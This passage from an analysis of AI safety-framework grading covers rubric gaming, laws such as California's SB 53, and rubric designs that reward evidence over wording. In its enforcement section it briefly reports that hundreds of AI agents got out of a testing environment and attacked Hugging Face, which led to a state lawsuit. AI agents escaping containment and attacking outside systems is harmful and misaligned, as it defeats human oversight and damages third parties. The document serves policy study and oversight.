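| xAI's missing Grok 4 documentation | No response | Pressure to release quickly |

SaferAI helped G42 before grading the company's framework, so the case shows that a company can adopt a grader's ideas, but not that a public score led G42 to change anything.

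The withdrawn promises suggest that developers do not chase scores, or at least do not value each point highly. In the effort model, a developer that valued points highly would not remove text it already had. But keeping that text may have become more restrictive as models approached the thresholds that would require a pause. A developer that likes points but fears being bound would drop the more restrictive promises and add less restrictive ones, which is roughly the pattern in Zhu's figures. A developer that never looked at its scores might do the same. No one knows how much more the frameworks would have weakened without grading.

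Research in other fields shows how to tell these explanations apart. Kogen (2022), one of two useful studies that Bommasani and colleagues describe, examined the influence of Ranking Digital Rights by reading its internal documents and interviewing representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews at AI developers could reveal whether the people who draft frameworks consult the rubrics as they write.

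Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three companies' face recognition systems and found that they were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the systems again a year later, along with two that the first audit had not covered. The original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the other two had gaps like those the first audit had found. The two added systems served as a comparison group, because their results suggest what might have happened without the audit. Since the researchers tested the systems themselves, a company couldn't improve its result by rewriting a policy.

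Safety frameworks offer no ungraded group for comparison, because SaferAI has graded all twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Comparing revisions from before and after SaferAI's detailed study doesn't help much, because the study appeared in December 2025 and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so either could have caused a change. The difference is also small in Zhu's data, where 78 percent of changes before that January weakened a commitment, compared with 72 percent after it.

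Even an experiment would be limited by the small number of companies. Suppose a grader published marks for six developers but not for six others, and five of the graded developers then improved their frameworks, compared with two of the others. A gap at least that large in favor of the graded group would still arise by chance about one time in eight.

A grader could learn more by randomizing criteria within each company. SaferAI, for example, could publish its marks and suggestions for a random half of its 65 criteria and hold back the rest until the developers had revised their frameworks. If they improved more on the published half, the published marks and suggestions would be the likely reason. The 780 marks would not be independent, because one team usually rewrites a whole framework, but researchers could compare each company's results on the two halves. They would still need test records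 or release decisions to find out whether practice had changed as well as the text.

A rougher check is possible with existing material, because SaferAI has published a suggestion for every mark and Zhu has released the coding of every change. If developers have been following SaferAI's advice, revisions since December 2025 should have moved toward its suggestions more often than earlier ones did. There should be no such shift on subjects that SaferAI's rubric does not cover, such as limits on amending the framework.

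## When a policy written for points becomes enforceable

A developer that copies a promise from a rubric just for the points has still made that promise publicly. Its employees may start to take it seriously, investors or customers may sue over it, and California can now fine the developer for breaking it. If these things happen often, the developer's motive matters less, and graders do some good by getting the promise written.

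### Growing into a promise

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between what a company says about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what it does is not necessarily bad, because describing a better company than the real one can push it to improve, even if it never fully lives up to the description. Lisa Koep found some support for this in interviews with CSR professionals. According to Emerald Publishing, one executive called public statements a "commitment device".

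The most detailed evidence comes from banks. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, studied the Equator Principles, ten voluntary principles for limiting the social and environmental harm from projects that banks finance, such as dams and mines. Campaigners had been attacking four large banks over their lending, and in June 2003 those four and six others launched the principles. An interviewee from a campaign group said that "merely issuing a press release" was enough to sign up. By September 2011, 70 institutions had joined.

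Many of the banks seem to have changed little at first. Some put projects in a lower risk category or relabeled the loans as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles didn't cover. One bank was surprised to hear that it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews and coded more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010. In the earlier documents, banks mostly wrote about how many institutions had signed up and why that was good for business. From 2007 they wrote more about putting the principles into practice, as campaigners had been demanding. Several interviewees described the principles as a Trojan horse. Banks had brought in sustainability specialists to apply them, and these specialists then pushed for more, sometimes together with the campaigners. One campaigner said that banks usually resisted a proposal,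 then came up with a watered-down version some years later.

Haack and colleagues call their evidence tentative and say they can't tell whether the criticism caused the banks to change what they talked about. A bigger problem is that most of their data are also text. A bank that stops boasting that it signed up and starts promising a training program has changed its wording, but perhaps not its lending. The Trojan horse story came up often in interviews but only twice in the documents, and some of the people telling it were describing their own influence.

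Critics also doubt that this kind of talk reliably helps. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers keep trying to persuade themselves of claims that don't match what the company does, employees notice, and the tension eventually leads them to disengage. Like the original thesis, this argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs.

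AI developers also employ specialists who can cite a published framework in an internal argument, and outside groups keep pressing the developers. But a developer can weaken its own framework, as several have done, whereas no bank could rewrite the Equator Principles on its own. A bank could ignore them, look for a loophole or leave, and campaigners could attack it for any of these. The banks had years to bring their practice into line with their promise, but a developer may drop its promise before its specialists can get the company to follow it.

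### Suing over a published statement

American companies can be liable for published statements that mislead consumers or investors, whatever their reason for publishing them. Regulators routinely apply this rule to privacy promises. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, penalized Twitter for using phone numbers it had collected for account security to target ads.

Investors have also recovered money over statements about safety. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, arguing that Massey had misled them about its safety record, including the accident rates it reported. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*. It later settled for $265 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

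Shareholders of the computer company Hewlett-Packard were less successful when they sued over its code of ethics. The company had promoted the code after a spying scandal, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, later resigned after an internal investigation found he had violated it. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the shareholders' claim, finding the code aspirational and too vague for investors to treat as a guarantee that executives were following it. The judges also noted that companies were effectively required to have such codes, and did not want every violation to become securities fraud.

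Massey's shareholders could point to figures that were right or wrong when the company published them, while Hewlett-Packard's code mostly described how people ought to behave. A promise about the future is also hard to attack as a false statement, unless the company already intended to break it. For an AI developer, "we test every model monthly" is therefore riskier than "we will test every model monthly", and "we aim to test our models regularly" carries hardly any risk. So this body of law gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the precision that earns points on rubrics.

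States have begun to bring similar claims against AI developers. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced a suit accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive practices, including concealing serious risks of ChatGPT (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

### California makes the framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody was misled. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception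 for failing to comply with the framework.

However, the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. It lists ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. A developer could presumably write that senior managers will decide case by case, and the state could then hold it only to that.

Of the three invented pause commitments discussed earlier, the one that promises the most would expose a developer to the most risk under this law. A developer can hardly violate a statement that it "may consider pausing". It can violate the rubric-shaped promise, but only if the chief executive doesn't approve an alternative safeguard in time. A developer that adopted the binding version would breach it by taking 73 hours to withdraw a model instead of 72.

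Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". The statute also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer that skips its monthly tests for a year might have committed one violation or twelve.

A developer can also change its framework with few restrictions. It must review the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The law doesn't require advance notice either, so read literally, it seems to let a developer change a rule up to 30 days before telling the public. The law does make silent revisions riskier, though. In 2025 Meta deleted "match or" from its framework without changing the version number. If it made the same edit today, it would probably have to explain why, provided the edit counted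 as material.

Amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

SB 53 does more to help people discover violations. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps it took to follow its framework. Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. These employees should have more leverage than the banks' sustainability specialists had, because they can warn their managers about a fine as well as bad publicity.

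### Enforcement so far

OpenAI has faced at least two public accusations of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused it of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. If OpenAI had promised to publish these assessments only "where appropriate", the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case.

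No one seems to have been fined for breaking a framework since then. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the title page of its complaint instead cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit followed an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI disputes the state's account and says it has published technical reports, notified the affected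 organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

The older laws give the state some advantages. Under them, a court can order a company to change its practices, whereas the penalty under SB 53 for violating a framework is only a fine. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under that law.

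Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, while only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If courts accept such suits, developers will have to consider many more potential plaintiffs when they draft a policy.

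### New York and the European Union

New York has also passed a law on safety frameworks, the RAISE Act, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), these developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

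The EU gives developers less freedom to promise little. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. They may update the framework but must record how and why they changed it. Under SB 53, a developer that deletes an awkward commitment has one fewer rule to break, but in the EU its framework may no longer meet the criteria.

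The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is many times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

### What a careful drafter would write

A developer's policy staff may want firm wording to earn rubric points, while its lawyers may want loose wording to avoid liability. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns of a "dual misrepresentation risk". Developers now publish frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports alongside their investor filings and marketing. If these contradict each other, a developer may be liable under both the new AI laws and older fraud and consumer protection laws. A developer can most easily keep these documents consistent by promising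 very little in any of them.

A simple calculation shows when the points are worth the risk. Let *B* be the value of the extra points for firm wording, and *q* the chance that the promise later becomes inconvenient. If it does, the developer can keep the promise at cost *C*, break it at an expected cost *L* (fines, legal fees and damage to its reputation, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out), or amend it in time at cost *A*. It will choose the cheapest, so firm wording pays if

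$$B > q \times \min(C, L, A)$$

Suppose firm wording on each duty earns points worth $0.5 million, breaking a promise costs $5 million, and amending one costs $1 million. The other numbers in the table are also invented, and all costs are in millions of dollars.

| Duty | Chance it becomes inconvenient | Cost of keeping it | Expected cost if amendment is possible | Expected cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
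| Publish test summaries | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Test every three months | 40% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pause training if safeguards are missing | 20% | 500 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the developer can amend its framework, it gains from firm wording on all three duties, because each expected cost is below $0.5 million. But when the promises become inconvenient, it will keep only the one about test summaries and amend the other two. The commitment to pause would impress a grader, but it would last only until the developer needed to pause. Anthropic similarly dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, although it gave other reasons for the change.

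If the developer can't amend its framework in time, it will write firm language about test summaries and loose language about testing schedules and pauses. So developers are most likely to make firm promises about easy duties and loose ones about difficult duties when they have much to lose by breaking or withdrawing a promise, and when a promise that is hard to keep earns about as many points as an easy one. Stricter rules on amendment would make promises more reliable, but developers would probably make fewer of them.

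Even without amending its promise to pause, a developer in this example would rather pay $5 million for breaking it than $500 million for keeping it. The promise would bind the developer only if breaking or amending it cost more than $500 million, and no developer would accept that penalty in exchange for points worth $500,000. Unless the developer planned to pause anyway, a law would have to require the pause.

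The cheapest firm promises are those that merely repeat the law. A drafter who knew both SB 53 and the rubrics might write:

"We will review this framework every year and publish any material change, with our reasons, within 30 days. We will report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Employees may report concerns anonymously and will receive monthly updates. If a model reaches a critical threshold, we will apply the safeguards we judge appropriate, which may include pausing its development."

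The first three sentences are firm, checkable and already required of large developers in California. The fourth covers the most expensive duty but leaves the decision to the developer. A grader who scored each sentence separately would find three good commitments and one weak one.

Existing frameworks already tend to be loosely worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development, and tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. But SB 53 can't be the main reason, because the companies wrote these frameworks before it took effect.

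A developer may also be able to satisfy both its policy staff and its lawyers by writing two documents, a detailed policy for graders and a more cautious framework for the state. Anthropic already publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, though perhaps only to organize its legal duties. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that the detailed policy also counts as one. Until a court does, graders can't assume that California can enforce the policy they score.

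## Rubric designs that make cosmetic gains harder

Graders can make it harder for a company to raise its score by writing alone, even though they can't fine it for breaking its promises. They decide how many points a promise earns, when it earns them, and how much companies know in advance. Using any of these choices this way has a drawback, usually that scores become less fair or harder to compare, or that grading takes longer.

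### Keeping companies guessing

A company can't tailor its policy to criteria it has never seen. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they didn't know what the exam would cover. They also describe how some American law schools responded to the published U.S. News ranking formula by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Even a performance indicator can therefore produce a cosmetic gain. In 2010 U.S. News signaled that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its method.

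Keeping a grader's checks secret doesn't always help. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares testing students with catching speeding drivers. Police who can't watch every road can announce where they will be or leave drivers to guess. A grader faces the same choice if it has time to check only 10 of a company's 50 commitments. Suppose each failed check costs the company $200,000 in lost business. If the grader keeps its choice secret, a company that neglects a commitment has a one in five chance of losing that amount, for an expected loss of $40,000.

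| Cost of keeping each commitment | Kept if the checks are secret | Kept if the grader announces them |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 10 |

Keeping the checks secret works for commitments that are easy to keep, and announcing them works for hard ones. Lazear similarly concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for students who learn easily. A grader of safety frameworks might therefore check a random selection of the easy commitments, such as publishing test summaries, and announce that it will always check the hard ones.

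Ederer and colleagues study a milder form of secrecy, in which people know the criteria but not the weights. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer doesn't know, but wants both done. If the two tasks earn equal rewards, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can instead let a coin toss decide which task will earn more, and keep the result secret until the work is finished. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both.

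Their equations can describe a company that divides its effort between text and practice. Suppose practice is 1.5 times as hard as text and each earns one point per unit. The company puts 1.00 units into text and none into practice. If a coin toss makes one of them worth two points and the other worthless, a moderately risk-averse company (risk aversion of 1 in the model) puts 0.44 units into text and 0.24 into practice. It does less in total, and its score now depends partly on luck. The method also fails if practice is much harder than text. With these numbers, the company returns to text alone once practice is about 2.8 times as hard, and in the earlier effort model it was eight times as hard.

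Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss is never the best method when the employer knows which task is easier, because the employer can announce a higher reward for the harder one. Graders usually know that writing a policy is easier than following it. Hidden weights could still help when the grader can't tell which of two clauses a particular company would find easier to honor.

### The case for open criteria

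A company that loses customers over a bad score should be able to find out why and contest it. Outsiders also need the criteria to check the grader's work. Readers can see that SaferAI treated G42's promise to consult experts inconsistently only because SaferAI published the reasoning behind its marks. A company that sincerely wants a good policy can also use a published rubric to learn what a good policy contains.

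Secrecy might also make scores less comparable. Large companies can hire former analysts, study their draft reports and work out much of a hidden rubric, while small ones can't. Gaming ability would then vary more between companies, and in Frankel and Kartik's model that variation makes a score misleading.

ERM found that companies' trust in the accuracy of ESG raters rose from 2.86 out of 5 in 2023 to 3.12 in 2025, and suggested that more transparent methods were the likely reason. This is weak support for transparency, because the change is small and companies may trust a rater more when they know how to satisfy it.

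A grader can get most of both benefits by publishing the criteria and weights without saying which commitments it will examine closely. Bevan and Hood, whom Ederer and colleagues quote, made a related proposal for English hospitals that were gaming their published targets. They compared it to an exam with unseen questions, where the safest way to prepare is to study the whole syllabus.

### What raters now disclose

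Since 2 July 2026, the European Union has required ESG raters to publish an overview of their methods, data sources and topics. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance factors in one rating must also publish the weight of each. Investors who use a rating and companies that receive one are entitled to more detail, including the key indicators and how they are weighted. A company drafting its next policy may therefore know more about the rubric than a journalist checking whether the policy deserved its points.

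Raters must also tell these investors and companies when a material change in method caused an upgrade or downgrade, and why they made the change. That should help investors recognize upgrades that companies did nothing to earn. But the regulation bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies, so a rater can keep a rubric that rewards empty policies as long as it discloses the required information.

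LSEG's 2026 scores go further toward openness. A-Team Insight's *LSEG Rebuilds ESG Scoring From Scratch* describes how LSEG replaced rankings against peers with fixed thresholds, published the weight it gives each theme, and excluded analysts' judgment. Fixed thresholds prevent one kind of cosmetic gain, in which an organization's score rises only because weaker peers join the ranking. In the earlier example of twelve water utilities, the five with an emissions policy each scored 0.79. If eight utilities without a policy joined the ranking, those five would each rise to 0.88.

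LSEG promises "full transparency" about every indicator and weight. At the launch, though, A-Team Insight noted that LSEG had not yet said in detail who sets the thresholds, how often they will change or whether it would publish the whole rubric. Excluding analysts' judgment protects the score from companies that argue forcefully, but it also gives drafters a more reliable idea of what will pass.

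Other raters have stopped making their scores public but still publish their criteria. MSCI made its ratings of more than 2,800 companies public in November 2019, according to Funds Europe's *MSCI makes ESG ratings public in transparency drive* (2019). ERM reports that MSCI and Sustainalytics both eliminated their public score databases in 2025. The page for MSCI's *ESG Ratings & Climate Search Tool* now directs visitors to a subscriber service, while MSCI says its methodologies are free on its website.

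Letting companies study the criteria while hiding the scores from the public is roughly the opposite of what a rater worried about gaming would do. The public can no longer see whose score rose after a new policy. A smaller audience could weaken the incentive to game a score, but investors, the audience companies care about most, can still buy the data.

### Fewer points for what is easy to write

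If a grader knows that text is easy to improve, it can give text less weight. Frankel and Kartik show why the weight should be even lower than the data seem to justify. In their example, companies' gaming ability varies as much as their natural conduct, and the two are unrelated. A reader estimates each company's conduct from its visible result and must decide how much to raise the estimate for each extra point. If no company gamed its result, the reader should raise it by one full point. The errors below follow from their formula.

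| Weight on the visible result | How the reader arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the result | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | Assumes that nobody games it | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting to the gaming until nothing changes | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to a lower weight | 0.29 |

Taking the result at face value is as bad as ignoring it, because companies then game it so much. Committing to a weight of 0.59 works best, but it leaves information unused, because companies game less at that weight and the data become reliable enough to justify 0.74. A reader who switched to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 until companies noticed and gamed more, which would raise it to 0.37.

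In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, the most accurate score gives too little weight to some features, to deter companies from distorting them, and too much to others, so that it is still right on average. A grader that publishes its weights can more easily stick to them than an investor can. Investors are better off seeing only the total score, because seeing every feature would tempt them to undo the weighting. Graders that publish every mark so that others can check their work also give investors the details they need to undo it.

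The effort model shows how much a lower weight could achieve.

| Weight on text | Weight on practice | Text | Practice | Text's share of the score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |

Halving the weight on policy text cuts the points a company gains from text by three quarters, because the company makes half as many improvements to the text and each one earns half as many points. The company's practices improve only if the grader shifts that weight to practice.

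Giving text less weight also reduces the credit for good text. Two AI developers might behave identically today, though one has made a binding promise to pause and the other a vague one. If the binding promise is better by one unit of text, their scores differ by 0.6 points under the original weights and 0.2 under those in the last row. Neither developer has ever had to pause, so the wording may be the only evidence of how they would differ. Measuring practice is also expensive. The World Benchmarking Alliance put more emphasis on performance in 2023, then left practices out of its 2026 round.

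### Evidence that someone used the clause

A grader can award part of the points for a clause and hold back the rest until the company shows that it has acted on it. A company that has done nothing would then have to invent records to get full points. For a testing schedule, the evidence could be the dates of the last four tests and the models tested. For a whistleblowing channel, it could be how many reports employees made and how many led to a change.

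The best evidence is often confidential. Sustainalytics stopped accepting non-public information from companies on 1 July 2025, so a risk committee's minutes can't raise a company's Sustainalytics score unless the company publishes them. The rule lets investors check everything behind a score, but it also encourages companies to rely again on polished public descriptions. AI developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. A developer could instead publish a summary and let an outsider check it against the full records.

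Some clauses may go unused for years because the emergency they cover never happens. EFF had this problem with its star for fighting government demands in court. A grader could accept a drill as evidence for an AI developer's promise to pause. In the drill, the company would stop a training run without warning its staff and report how long that took.

### Counting kept and broken promises

Graders could also keep a list of each company's promises and record what became of them. Suppose a kept promise earns one point, a broken one loses *p* points, and an untested one earns nothing. A company that expects to keep a promise with probability *q* gains on average only if

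$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If a kept promise earns one point and the penalty for a broken one is also one point, a company can expect to gain from any promise it is more than 50 percent sure to keep. With a penalty of three points, the company has to be more than 75 percent sure. That threshold drops to 60 percent if the grader discovers only half of all broken promises and gives no points for the rest.

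Under this method, a vague promise stays on the list but gets no credit, because nobody can establish that a company kept its word to "consider" something.

But penalizing broken promises can also punish ambition. Suppose each kept promise earns one point and each broken one loses three. A developer that makes ten promises and keeps eight scores two points, the same as one that makes two easy promises and keeps both. With any higher penalty, the cautious developer scores higher. The grader could publish the number of promises kept and broken alongside the score, so that readers can see the difference. Withdrawing a promise would also have to carry a penalty, or a company could avoid losing points by deleting a promise just before breaking it.

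### Deducting for exceptions and silent amendments

Raters already deduct points for controversies. In an example of its updated method, MSCI (2025) starts with a score of 9.0 for a company's practices and subtracts 1.3 for controversies, leaving 7.7. A grader could treat exceptions similarly, deducting points from every commitment that an exception can weaken.

Suppose a framework earns 75 percent on each of ten safeguard criteria worth three points apiece, for a total of 22.5 points, but also lets the chief executive replace any safeguard. The framework keeps at least 20 points if the grader counts that exception under only one criterion, but 7.5 if the grader caps all ten at 25 percent because of it.

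If a rubric penalizes exceptions, companies may stop writing them down. A framework that doesn't specify who can waive a rule probably leaves that power with senior managers, so the rubric should deduct as many points for silence as for an unlimited exception. It should deduct few points for a narrow exception that needs an outsider's approval, because real emergencies happen.

Unannounced changes to a framework are easier to catch. A grader can save a copy of each framework every week and have software compare it with the last one. This would have caught Meta's deletion of "match or" within a week. The grader should deduct points for failing to announce a change, not for the change itself, since a developer that discovers a bad threshold ought to fix it.

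Under its *Methodology Review and Change Management Policy Statement* (2026), the rater LSEG publishes a new version of its rules when it makes a material change, along with its reasons and the date the change takes effect. LSEG decides case by case which changes are material. It records the others only internally, though it may mention them in a later update. A developer with the same policy could easily decide that deleting two words was immaterial. Graders could avoid disputes over which changes are material by giving full marks only to developers that publish a marked-up copy showing every change.

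### Raising the criteria

A criterion stops being useful when nearly everyone meets it. Twelve developers form 66 pairs. If six developers have the clause a criterion requires, the criterion separates 36 of those pairs, but it separates only 11 if eleven developers have the clause. The criterion still adds points to nearly every score, so the whole industry appears to have improved.

Fixed thresholds make cosmetic gains more likely. Under LSEG's new method, the median score of large and mid-sized companies rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. Companies may have improved their conduct or only their reports. LSEG reviews its methods at least once a year and can change thresholds and indicators, much as EFF made its stars harder to earn.

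Each change makes it harder to compare scores over time, so LSEG is running its old and new scores in parallel until at least the end of 2027. Running both sets is expensive, but a grader that rates twelve companies could do it with little extra work.

If a grader drops the old criterion, a developer can delete the clause that satisfied it without losing points. It would be safer to make the clause a condition for earning points on the new criterion. The new criterion should also require a different kind of evidence, because asking for more detail only gives the drafters more to write. Once most developers have promised regular tests, for instance, the points could go to those that publish the test dates.

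### Auditors inside the company

Graders can't see much of the evidence they need because it is inside the company. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much these audits help graders will depend on whether auditors examine test records and waivers as well as the written framework, and on how many of their findings become public.

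Two developers have already given outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

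In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

People with this kind of access might learn how often managers have waived a rule, or how hard the company looked for a dangerous ability before concluding that a model didn't have it. But the agreed scope could leave out waivers, and if a report arrives three months after a model's release, customers may already have moved on to the next model. Graders could ask assessors to publish their scope, the length of any delay and the number of redactions.

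Rubrics that reward outside audits can also produce cosmetic gains. SaferAI's rubric gives points for promising such audits, so a developer can earn those points before an auditor has found anything. Vague policies are also the easiest to comply with, so graders that reward clean audit reports may encourage developers to loosen their policies. To prevent this, auditors would have to report how much each rule requires as well as whether the developer followed it.

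Auditors may also hesitate to criticize a company that decides whether they can return. The EU addresses similar conflicts by barring ESG rating analysts from taking part in fee negotiations with the companies they rate, and from taking a senior management job at one of those companies within nine months of rating it. If an analyst joins a rated company within a year of leaving the rater, the rater must review the analyst's last year of relevant work for conflicts of interest. Similar rules would make sense for AI auditors, especially if the auditors come from the same small group of specialists as the developers' own safety staff.

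### A pause criterion, rewritten

SaferAI's criterion on pausing is worth 3.25 of the rubric's 100 points, and a developer can earn nearly all of those 3.25 by writing text alone. A version that used these remedies might distribute the points like this.

| Evidence | Marks |
|---|---|
| The framework names who must order the pause | 5 |
| It has a trigger that outsiders can check | 5 |
| It sets a time limit for acting | 5 |
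| It covers both development and release | 5 |
| An outside laboratory has run the trigger test in the past six months and published the result | 30 |
| An auditor with inside access has confirmed a stop in the past year: a real one if a model reached the trigger, otherwise an unannounced drill | 50 |

Three further rules would apply:

- The developer gets at most 10 marks if anyone at the company can waive the pause or replace the required safeguards alone, or if the framework doesn't say who can.
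- It loses 20 marks for changing the clause without announcing it.
- It gets nothing if a model reached the trigger and the developer carried on.

The three invented commitments discussed earlier would now earn much less for their wording. The table converts the marks into points toward SaferAI's total.

| Version | Main clause on SaferAI's scale | Wording alone, rewritten criterion | Most it could earn with evidence |
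|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rubric-shaped | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Binding | 2.93 | 0.65 | 3.25 |

The rubric-shaped version gets 10 marks for its time limit and scope. It can't earn more, however many drills the developer runs, until the developer removes the chief executive's power to approve alternative safeguards. The binding version gets all 20 marks for wording and can earn the other 80 through tests and drills.

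The grader can publish all of this in advance except the date of the drill and the training run it will interrupt. The auditor should choose both, because the developer could otherwise pick a small, unimportant experiment.

Even a good drill shows only that a developer can stop a training run. Interrupting a run for an afternoon costs little, and a drill can't show whether the company would accept a real pause that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The criterion also favors developers that can afford to host auditors. A small developer with an excellent framework and a recent outside test would get 50 out of 100, unless a grader or regulator paid for someone to watch the drill.
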